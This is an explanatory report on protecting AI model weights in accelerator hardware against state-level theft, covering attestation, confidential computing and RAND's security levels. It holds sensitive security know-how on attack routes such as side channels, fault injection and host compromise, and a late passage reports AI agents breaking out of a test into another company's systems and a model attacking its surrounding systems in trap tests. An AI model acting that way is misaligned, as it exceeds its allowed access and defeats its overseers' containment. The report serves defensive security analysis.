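# Hardware security for AI accelerators against state-level attackers

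## What is inside an AI server and what an attacker can take from it

An AI server is a computer built around several *AI accelerators*, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. Companies use these servers to train models and then to run them for users, which is called inference. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the *model weights*. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (the order in which the calculation uses the weights) can run the model on other hardware and change it. Hardware security for accelerators concerns who can read or alter the weights, the users' questions and the model's answers while they are inside the machine.

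### The parts of the machine

Accelerators take their work from a *host*, a fairly ordinary computer with a central processor (CPU), its own memory and an operating system. The host fetches the model, passes it to the accelerators, sends them each request and collects the result. For example, NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server sold for both training and inference, holds eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, about 2.3 terabytes (TB) in all, and two Intel CPUs with another 2 to 4 TB between them. Eight self-encrypting drives store data locally, two smaller drives hold the operating system, and eight network ports connect the server to other servers at up to 800 gigabits per second each. The trays that carry the motherboard and the GPUs slide out on rails for easy servicing.

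The GPUs use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. The *interconnect* is the set of links that carry data between accelerators, or between an accelerator and its host. In NVIDIA's servers, the GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink and with the CPU usually over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard that also connects the graphics card in a desktop computer. Newer designs spread the same parts over a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with 20.7 TB of HBM.

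Several layers of software run beneath the programs a customer sees. *Firmware* is the low-level software on a chip's own control processors. CPUs, GPUs, network cards and drives all have firmware, and much of it starts before the operating system does. A *hypervisor* divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, so a cloud company can rent parts of a server to different customers, called tenants. The server's board also has a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer with its own network port that lets an administrator see the screen, use the keyboard and attach storage remotely. It runs even when the main system is off. An intruder in any of these layers may be able to bypass the protections in the layers above. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a reference paper from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium,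 gives this risk as the reason for building protection into the silicon.

### The size of a large model

The size of a model in bytes is its number of parameters (for practical purposes, its weights) times the number of bytes that each one occupies. Developers of closed models seldom publish either figure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. An exact figure is available for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI offers for anyone to download. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, so half a byte each:

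2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

That is 1.4 TB, plus a little for the scaling factors this number format needs. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the same model would take 5.6 TB.

A model with 1.4 TB of weights fits on a cheap portable drive but not on a single GPU. Each GPU holds 288 GB, so the weights alone fill most of five GPUs, and a working system needs room for other data too. The model is therefore spread across several accelerators, and the links between them also need protection. At its full rated speed, one of the DGX B300's 800-gigabit ports could carry the whole model out in 14 seconds. The management controller's port, at 1 gigabit per second, would need a little over three hours.

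### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*Confidentiality*, one of the three goals that security engineers commonly set, means that nobody reads data without permission. For an AI company, the most serious breach of confidentiality is the theft of a model's weights. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on defending AI labs against states, said in the talk *Security* that the lost investment is the lesser harm. The greater harm is that a thief can remove the developer's safety training, and the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. Thiergart also mentioned algorithmic secrets, which are worth stealing even though they may amount to only a couple of lines of code.

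*Integrity* means that nobody changes data or code without permission. In AI, one example of a breach is tampering with a model's weights. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey led from MIT, cites work in which small changes to a network's parameters dramatically changed its predictions. A saboteur may prefer something less visible. Thiergart was concerned about covert sabotage that gradually degrades a model and uses up a developer's resources before anyone finds the cause. Loss of integrity can also lead to loss of confidentiality, because altered code can send the weights out.

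*Availability* means that the system works when its users need it, so a halted cluster is a loss of availability. The hardware protections on accelerators do little to prevent this. Anyone with administrator rights on the host, or with physical access, can shut the machine down, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The Confidential Computing Consortium likewise puts denial-of-service attacks outside the scope of confidential computing.

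### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data is *at rest* on a drive, *in transit* on a network and *in use* while a processor works on it. Standard encryption protects data on the drive and the network well, because data can be stored and sent without being decrypted. Inference, however, consists largely of multiplying the weights with numbers that represent the user's input. Encrypted weights look like random noise, and multiplying with them gives more noise, so the hardware has to hold the true values at some point. Homomorphic encryption methods compute directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs.

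The weights stay exposed for as long as the server offers the model, because operators load them into the accelerators' memory once and leave them there. They do this because only HBM is fast enough to deliver the weights well. For each token (a word or part of a word), Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters, or about 52 GB of weights at half a byte each, and memory has to deliver this much data repeatedly. In the Vera Rubin design, NVIDIA rates the HBM of a pair of GPUs at 38.5 TB per second, compared with 1.8 TB per second for their link to the CPU.

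*Confidential computing* aims to protect data while it is being processed. It runs the work inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot see or change the data inside, or change the code that runs there.

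### One request, from storage to answer

Suppose a developer runs a model on servers rented from a cloud company, and a user sends it a question. ANSSI classifies the people who might interfere by their position: another tenant on the same machine, an administrator of the cloud service, someone with physical access such as a technician, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Their opportunities to interfere vary by stage. The weights enter the server once, when it loads the model, while questions and answers travel with every request.

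Before this, the weights are encrypted in storage. An administrator who copies the file or a technician who removes a drive can't run the model without the key. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may keep stolen ciphertext until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Encryption also protects only the copies that the developer has encrypted. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, where no protection built into an accelerator can help.

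Next the host copies the encrypted file into its memory. In a conventional set-up, the host's software then receives the key from a key management service and decrypts the weights in ordinary memory. The cloud administrator can then read them, because the hypervisor has access to the memory of every virtual machine it runs. An intruder who has taken over the host can read them too, and Lee and colleagues point out that the intruder can reach the data without attacking the accelerator. Another tenant should see nothing at this stage, unless a flaw in the hypervisor lets a program break out of its virtual machine.

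With a TEE, the key service releases the weights' key only after *attestation*. The hardware produces a signed statement of its identity and the firmware and code it has loaded, along with a newly generated public key. The service checks the signature and the contents, then uses that public key to encrypt the weights' key so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The administrator now sees ciphertext in memory. An attacker can still get the key in two ways. First, anyone who can edit the service's rules can grant themselves the key, so a stolen administrator account at the developer may be enough. Second, the signature depends on a *root of trust*, the small piece of hardware that every other check on the chip relies on, which typically holds a secret key placed there by the manufacturer. A supplier who kept a copy of that secret could forge the statement and receive the weights on an unprotected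 machine.

The weights then cross the PCIe link to the accelerator. A technician could attach a device to this link, and a hostile administrator controls the host software that moves the data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, treats the link as untrusted for both reasons. Usually, the CPU's TEE re-encrypts the weights and puts them in a staging buffer outside its protected memory, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator gets the key. The CPU then only forwards ciphertext, so the host needs no TEE for this purpose.

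*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model weights for the compute cores to use, nor its NVLink connections to other GPUs. It says the next generation encrypts both. NVIDIA says its newest generation extends confidential computing across the full rack. How much unencrypted HBM matters depends on the attacker. A technician can remove an ordinary memory module from a server and read it in another machine, because the contents persist briefly after the power goes off. HBM has no removable module or exposed wiring, so some designers treat it as part of the trusted chip. Gu and colleagues say the H100's protections don't cover an attacker who opens the package to probe the HBM, but they describe this attack as difficult and likely to ruin the chip. A state may accept losing chips this way if it can buy more.

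A *side channel* is a physical or timing by-product of computation that shows what a chip is computing. The Consortium's example is a chip that processes a secret number bit by bit, with one operation for a 0 and two for a 1, so a recording of its power use reveals the number. Weights are harder to recover this way. Lee and colleagues explain that many arithmetic units run at once, which blurs the signal, and that a model contains far more secret data than the 128 or 256 bits of a cryptographic key. Many attacks on accelerators aim to recover the model's architecture instead. But the key that decrypts the weights is also that short, so an attacker may do better to target it.

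*Fault injection* means disturbing a chip so that it makes errors that help the attacker. For instance, a glitch in the clock signal can make a processor skip an instruction, such as a security check. Both kinds of attack are easiest for a technician with physical access to the machine, though Lee and colleagues also report remote versions, including one that reads the chip's power use through its own monitoring software. A malicious supplier can act earlier, by adding extra circuitry during design or manufacture. This circuitry, called a hardware trojan, can leak data or cause errors, and factory tests can miss it if it rarely activates.

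The answer goes back by the same route, encrypted again before it leaves the accelerator. In the simpler arrangement, the user's own encryption ends at the cloud provider's entry point, so the provider can read both question and answer. In the stricter one, only code inside the TEE can decrypt them. That code also handles the unencrypted weights and can send data outside, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit it. An attacker who tampers with the code or exploits a bug in it can make it send out pieces of the weights in place of answers. Anyone watching the encrypted traffic would have little besides its volume and timing to tell the two apart.

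## Why safe deployment is said to depend on secure hardware

An attacker who gets the weights out of a server has a complete copy of the model, and the developer can't take it back. This risk is the basis of an argument that developers should secure their hardware before they deploy their most capable models. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls the weights.
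2. The most capable states want those weights and can mount very large operations to get them.
3. The software that protects the weights depends on the hardware underneath it.
4. Hardware takes years to change.
5. Therefore developers must secure the hardware before they deploy their most capable models.

Most of the support for the premises comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the American research institute RAND interviewed about 30 experts, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. Neither document draws the conclusion. RAND leaves it to others to decide how much protection a given model needs, and Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of top-level security by the time they need it.

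The argument also makes an unlisted assumption that a state with a stolen copy could do serious harm that it couldn't do otherwise. Several objections target this assumption rather than the listed premises.

### What a developer loses with the weights

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that many safeguards depend on control of the weights. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it is the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, and in the company's tests it refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for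 misuse and can stop a task, treats accounts that seem risky more strictly, and at first gives the advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

Only the refusals among these safeguards are in the weights. OpenAI runs the others on its own servers, and a thief would not run them. The thief could also remove the refusals with further training, as Thiergart has warned. A developer can suspend an account or withdraw a model from its service, but neither step affects a stolen copy.

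A thief who has the weights needs little else. RAND names two further requirements: the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The first premise therefore looks solid. A state with few accelerators could run only a few copies of a very large model, which limits the harm somewhat, but a few copies may be plenty for finding software flaws.

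### What a state can bring to the theft

RAND sorts attackers into five *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scale. Each capacity describes a single operation, and the figures are rough upper limits.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
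| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal group; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
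| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Thiergart and colleagues design their standard against OC5 operations. Besides people and money, these operations can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, as well as state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications. Even the most capable states run only a handful of them, but those same states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An AI developer should therefore expect to face OC4, and would face OC5 only if a state ranked the developer's models among its highest priorities.

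Thiergart and colleagues think some models will be high-priority targets for states. They are mainly concerned about a company close to automating AI research, whose models could speed up the development of better ones. A state would have strong reasons to acquire these models or to stop a rival from having them.

There is little direct evidence of such thefts. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and both became public, whereas a spy agency would probably want to keep a stolen model secret. But many of RAND's national security experts said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence either way, and the second premise is mostly an inference from states' motive and ability.

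A state might have reason to spend up to $1 billion on stealing a model, even though training one cost less than $200 million in 2024. The $1 billion is a ceiling, and RAND points out that states use the same tools and access in many operations, so one more operation costs far less than building the capability. A state may also have the money for training but lack the chips or the know-how.

### What the security levels ask of hardware

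RAND's report lists 38 *attack vectors*, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They include running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, getting physical access, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting or planting employees. Experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each capacity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can ignore those eight only if it is worried about criminals but not states.

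RAND then defined five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, one for each capacity. An SL3 system can likely stop criminal groups and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely stop most OC4 operations. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. It also lists what it considers the minimum measures for each level.

Hardware requirements grow with the security level. SL1 needs little more than modern devices with a root of trust, and SL3 adds careful choice of hardware suppliers. The large change comes at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software guarantees or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The benchmark adds confidential computing with protection against physical attack, a protection that GPU versions lacked in 2024. Every outside connection must go through simple, specialised chips that can't run arbitrary code, and the hardware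 must limit how much data can leave. SL4 also requires an audit of the code inside every device, and RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" in this area.

RAND offers two ways to store the weights at SL5: on a network with no outside connection, or in a new device modelled on the *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant box that banks and certificate authorities use for their most valuable cryptographic keys. The box uses a key on request but never releases it. An AI version would hold the weights and return only answers. RAND also wants formal verification of critical components, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each must hold even if all the others fail.

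These lists support the third premise, at least when the attacker is a state. But secure hardware isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't fix bugs in programs that have permission to read the weights.

The Astra tests make the premise somewhat stronger. In one test, the model combined several flaws it found in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. If attackers get models like this, protections that don't rely on the operating system become more valuable. But the accelerator's firmware is software too, and such a model may well find flaws there. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

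RAND concluded in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called SL5 "currently not possible". In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, memory isolation and code checks in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation depend on the CPU's TEE, and the threat models of commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

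RAND's experts disagreed widely about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. The argument for securing hardware first holds only if both views are wrong. If SL3 is enough, developers don't need special hardware. If nothing stops an OC5 operation, the wait for secure hardware would never end, and a developer would have to decide on other grounds whether to build the model at all.

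### Years for a chip, weeks for a model

Thiergart and colleagues say security features in accelerators take years to develop. A customer who wants such a feature has to approach the manufacturer while it is still designing the chip's architecture, because a later request can't change the product. RAND likewise expected some of its SL5 measures to take years.

AI developers may get little warning that a model needs stronger security. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September, which was too soon for any manufacturer to have altered a chip. In those 27 days, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted network access, expanded its monitoring and encrypted checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.

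This comparison is probably the best reason for the word "before" in the conclusion. A developer that starts thinking about hardware when a model turns out to be dangerous has to either hold the model back for years or release it on the chips it already has.

The fourth premise applies mainly to features inside the chip. A company can put ordinary accelerators in a guarded building, cut the outside network connection, remove radios and cameras, and install low-bandwidth cables. None of this requires a new chip, although Thiergart and colleagues warn that suitable buildings also take years to plan and construct. A developer that starts late can therefore still improve its hardware security, though it can't implement everything on RAND's lists.

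### People and software as cheaper routes

A state has little reason to open up a chip if it can bribe an engineer. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Some technical attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can often reach the weights independently, so spending more on defending against one doesn't make up for neglecting another.

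A small calculation shows what this means for hardware. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there are five independent routes to the weights (software flaws, stolen passwords, insiders, suppliers and the hardware itself) and each gives an attacker a 10% chance of success per year. The chance that at least one of them works is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%

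If the developer closes the hardware route completely and leaves the other four as they are, the chance is:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, or 34%

Perfect hardware security would lower the chance of theft by only seven percentage points, so it is far from sufficient. But secure hardware is necessary to get the chance below 10%, because that much risk would remain if the developer closed the other four routes and ignored hardware.

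The benefit of securing hardware also depends on how well the developer has secured everything else. If the other four routes each have a 1% chance of success and the hardware route still has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13.5%. Closing the hardware route reduces this to 3.9%. Most of the gain from secure hardware therefore comes late, after the developer has reduced the risks from people and software, although the hardware work has to start early.

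The calculation treats the routes as separate, and in practice they aren't. An attacker who finds the hardware closed may put more effort into bribery, so the real gain could be smaller than seven points. It could also be larger, because good hardware can make other routes less useful. If an accelerator keeps the weights from the host, an intruder who takes over the host can't just copy them, and neither can an employee with an administrator's password. Suppose that closing the hardware route also halves the chance of success through software flaws and through insiders, to 5% each:

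1 − (0.9² × 0.95²) = 0.27, or 27%

This is the best reply to the objection. RAND wanted the AI version of the security module for much the same reason, so that nobody, including the staff, could use the weights except in a few predetermined ways. The reply works only if the hardware keeps the weights from the host and the staff in practice.

### Getting the capability without the weights

Other objections grant that hardware can protect the weights, but hold that a state can get much the same capability in other ways.

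Some companies publish their weights, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3. RAND says that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. If open models match the best closed ones within months, a thief gains only those months, and secure hardware delays the spread of a dangerous capability without preventing it. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Defenders could use a few months to repair the flaws that a model like Astra finds. A company close to automating its own research might also gain more from a few months' lead than companies do today. This objection to securing weights is weaker for models that a company keeps to itself, since these may be well ahead of anything the public can see.

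A state can also copy much of a model's behaviour through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the existing model's outputs. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, along with *model extraction*, an attempt to recover the model itself through queries. Its experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible these AI-specific attacks were. Thiergart and colleagues consider the danger serious enough to count a model's outputs among the assets that need protection.

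Chip security does little against distillation, because the model's answers are supposed to leave the machine. RAND concedes that even its AI security module wouldn't prevent abuse of the normal interface. It suggests limiting the number of queries and monitoring for suspicious patterns. Both are software measures, and a patient attacker with many accounts might stay below the limits. Still, distillation requires many queries, which the developer has a chance to notice, and the resulting model may be weaker than the original. Stealing the weights gives an attacker the original model, which they can work on in private.

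A state can also benefit from the ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A state that gets these techniques early can make up for some of its shortage of chips.

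Ideas are much harder to contain than weights, which a company can restrict to a few servers, because ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. At a workshop in May 2025, participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, a central part of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for ideas. Six are specific to ideas, including watching someone's screen over their shoulder and getting staff to reveal information in conversation. The workshop's experts consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the top threat.

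Secure hardware cannot stop researchers from revealing what they know, so the highest level of protection for insights depends on restricting the researchers themselves. It bans remote work on the protected ideas, restricts travel, keeps people from moving between the most secret projects, and includes living quarters on site. Many researchers would probably refuse these restrictions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights give immediate capability, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A state that has all of these may prefer to steal training methods, because it can use them for successive generations of models. A state with enough chips to run a large model but too few to train one would prefer the weights. Secure accelerators do more against a state that wants weights than against one that wants training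 methods.

### What OpenAI required before release

In practice, developers haven't waited for SL5. When RAND wrote its report, several companies had published policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities, but these did not yet contain concrete security plans. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards for a Critical model against misuse by malicious people and against harmful actions by the model that nobody authorised. Theft of the weights by a state is not among these dangers, and the post sets no requirement for hardware.

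OpenAI strengthened its protection of the weights. On 7 August it promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports encryption and tighter access controls for the checkpoints, and says the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even for internal use of such a model.

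These measures make it harder to steal a saved copy, but they don't remove the problem of data in use, which OpenAI acknowledged in an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*.

OpenAI released Astra, a Critical model, on existing hardware, which shows that it judged the remaining risk acceptable under its own framework. The release is much weaker evidence that the risk was small, because neither OpenAI nor the public would necessarily know if a state had copied the weights. It is therefore limited evidence against the argument that safe deployment depends on secure hardware.

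A break-in earlier that summer had already forced OpenAI to change its security. During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, the company's own AI agents (models that can use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code and isolated risky work from the internet more strictly. It also removed some shared services, reduced standing access rights and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

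These repairs all change software, networks or procedures, not chips or their firmware. This suggests that the agents got out through ordinary weaknesses in software and network design, although a list of repairs does not fully explain the causes. Memory encryption would probably have made no difference, because the agents were doing work that OpenAI had started itself. The later tests also concentrated on the models' behaviour, with OpenAI setting traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

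The incident has some bearing on hardware. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider, and they expect much of the defence against states to work against such a model too. For instance, a physical limit on outgoing data applies whether a spy or the model itself is sending the weights.

### Internal use and public service

The hardware security a developer needs depends on the kind of deployment. A public service has to answer questions from strangers, so the developer can't isolate the model. RAND's SL5 benchmark relies on the AI version of the security module for this case, but in 2024 RAND knew of no existing one. RAND also left basic design questions open, such as how the devices would exchange weights and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the results. The claim that secure hardware is necessary therefore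 has good support for public services that must withstand the strongest states, but the hardware they need may not exist yet.

Internal use is easier to protect. A company can run the model on an isolated network for its own researchers, which removes the anonymous customers and most of the opportunity for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for this case. They expect the economic value of the best models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company and less from paying customers. Isolation can replace some chip features, but they still want accelerators that protect the weights if an attacker takes over the host, taps the links between chips or attacks the chip physically.

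Internal use also reveals a weakness in the conclusion that secure hardware is needed by deployment. If the premises are right, the hardware has to be in place before training starts, because the weights are in the accelerators' memory during training and a state can steal a model as soon as it exists. A company that postpones a public release until better chips arrive still has the finished weights on its current machines.

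## How a chip proves what it is and what firmware it runs

Before sending weights to an accelerator in someone else's data centre, a developer needs to know that the chip is genuine and runs the manufacturer's firmware. Attestation gives evidence of both. That evidence depends on every step the chip takes from power-on, so an attacker who breaks an early step can usually falsify the later ones.

Attestation relies on two standard cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. If one bit of the data changes, the value changes completely, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same value. A *digital signature* is made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Manufacturers normally sign the hash of their firmware instead of the whole file, so if an attacker can make malicious firmware with the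 same hash, the signature will be valid for that firmware too.

### From power-on to a signed report

At the factory, the manufacturer burns a unique secret number into each chip's *fuses*, tiny switches that can be set only once. The chip also has a small program in read-only memory, the *boot ROM*, which runs before any other code. An attacker can't replace the boot ROM, but the manufacturer can't easily fix flaws in it.

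The boot ROM loads the first piece of firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. The firmware runs only if the signature is valid, and it then checks the next piece in the same way. This procedure is called *secure boot*, and the series of checks is called a *chain of trust*.

Secure boot gives a remote customer no information, so the chip also *measures* its firmware by hashing each piece before running it and keeping the hash. This process, called *measured boot*, records all the code the chip loaded, including validly signed code that the customer doesn't want, such as an old version with a known flaw.

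The chip then needs a key to sign the measurements. If every version of the firmware could use the same key, a bad version could sign a false list. A method called DICE, from an industry standards body named the Trusted Computing Group, solves this by creating a new secret for each stage. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust, uses DICE in roughly this way:

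new secret = HMAC(previous secret, hash of the next firmware)

HMAC mixes a key with data so that nobody can recover the key from the result. The chip calculates a pair of signing keys from the new secret. Altered firmware has a different hash, so it gets a different secret and different keys. Each stage also hides its own secret from the next stage. Malicious firmware in a late stage therefore can't calculate the keys the genuine version would have had, but malicious code in an early stage can, because it holds the secret from which the chip derives all the later ones.

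*Certificates* link these keys to the manufacturer. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the chip's identity key, and the identity key signs one for the attestation key, sometimes with further keys in between. The customer's checking program, the *verifier*, only has to know the manufacturer's root public key in advance. It sends the chip a new random number, which the chip includes in its signed report, so an attacker can't pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier then checks the certificates up to the root key and compares the measurements with published reference values.

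### The boot order of NVIDIA's H100

The H100 has three small control processors that matter here. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, describe them as the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts first; the GPU System Processor (GSP), which sets up and manages the GPU; and the Secure Processor (SEC2), which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing. Some boards also have a separate security controller made by Microchip. The start-up sequence runs as follows:

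1. The Microchip controller, where there is one, checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own boot ROM checks it too.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the CPU's TEE, puts two pieces of GSP firmware into unprotected memory outside it: a loader and the main program. It tells the FSP where the loader is and passes on the loader's hash, public key and signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and lets it run.
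4. The loader copies the main program into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2.

The GSP firmware usually comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without changing the chip. The firmware sits in memory that the untrusted host can modify before the GPU copies it. The GPU can detect tampering by checking the firmware's signatures, as long as it checks its own copy. If it checked the firmware before copying it, a hostile host could replace the code between the two steps.

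### Five certificates and 64 measurements

The verifier for the H100 runs inside the CPU's TEE and first collects five certificates. The GPU provides two, for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver provides the other three: one for the NVIDIA authority that signs the identities of individual GPUs, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and matching false certificates. It also queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

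The GPU's fuses hold its identity key from the time of manufacture. As in DICE, the GPU derives an attestation key from this fused secret and its firmware measurements, then signs its report with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the graphics board.

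The verifier uses these version numbers to download the matching *reference integrity manifests* from another NVIDIA server. These are signed lists of the hashes that NVIDIA expects. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures through a separate certificate chain, then compares every measurement with the permitted values. Attestation fails if any measurement doesn't match. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

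Passing the check shows that the GPU loaded firmware that NVIDIA released, not that the firmware is free of flaws. The GPU hashes the code when it loads it, so exploiting a bug in the running firmware doesn't change the hash. The check doesn't detect design weaknesses either, such as the one Gu and colleagues found on an H100 in confidential-computing mode, where some details of the commands between driver and GPU were unencrypted. The measurements also don't cover the developer's own inference program, which needs a separate check.

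Parts of this account are inference, because most of the H100's firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could not observe the code running inside the GPU, so they recorded what passed between NVIDIA's software and the chip, read the open-source parts of the driver, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. The certificates and the report format are well supported, since the researchers extracted them from a working system. The boot order comes from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum, and nobody outside the company has seen how the GSP hands over to SEC2.

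It is unclear which processor does the attesting. It is the FSP according to a 2023 NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 according to the patents. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That's right for a customer who has to trust the whole chip anyway, but a researcher looking for flaws needs to know, because a bug in the firmware that produces the report is much more serious than a bug elsewhere. The arrangement may also have changed since then. Driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP in the Blackwell generation, which reverses the H100's order.

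### What open designs let outsiders check

Caliptra is an attempt to replace closed roots of trust with a shared public design. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that runs the project, names Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners. The design is a block smaller than one square millimetre that manufacturers build into a larger chip, such as a CPU, GPU or network card. The project publishes the specification, the firmware and the hardware description that engineers turn into circuits, and it asks manufacturers to use them unchanged.

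With these files, an outsider can check the kinds of details that Gu and colleagues had to guess about the H100. The specification lists 12 steps for verifying firmware, which anyone can compare with the published boot code. The files also show how the hardware handles the fused secret. The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form. At power-on, the hardware decrypts it, derives the chip's identity from it, and immediately erases the decrypted copy, which software can never read. The hardware also clears the secrets before the debugging port opens.

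People outside the chip companies do some of this checking. The British non-profit lowRISC is working with Google and Microsoft on public tests for version 2.2, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). The tests cover parts including the encryption engine, the random number generator and the processor core.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. CHIPS Alliance excludes the physical layout, the factory's own components, the testing of finished chips, and attacks that open the chip's package from the Caliptra specification. Caliptra also covers only the root of trust, so an accelerator could contain it and still run large amounts of closed firmware. Caliptra would measure that firmware accurately, but outsiders still wouldn't know what the firmware does.

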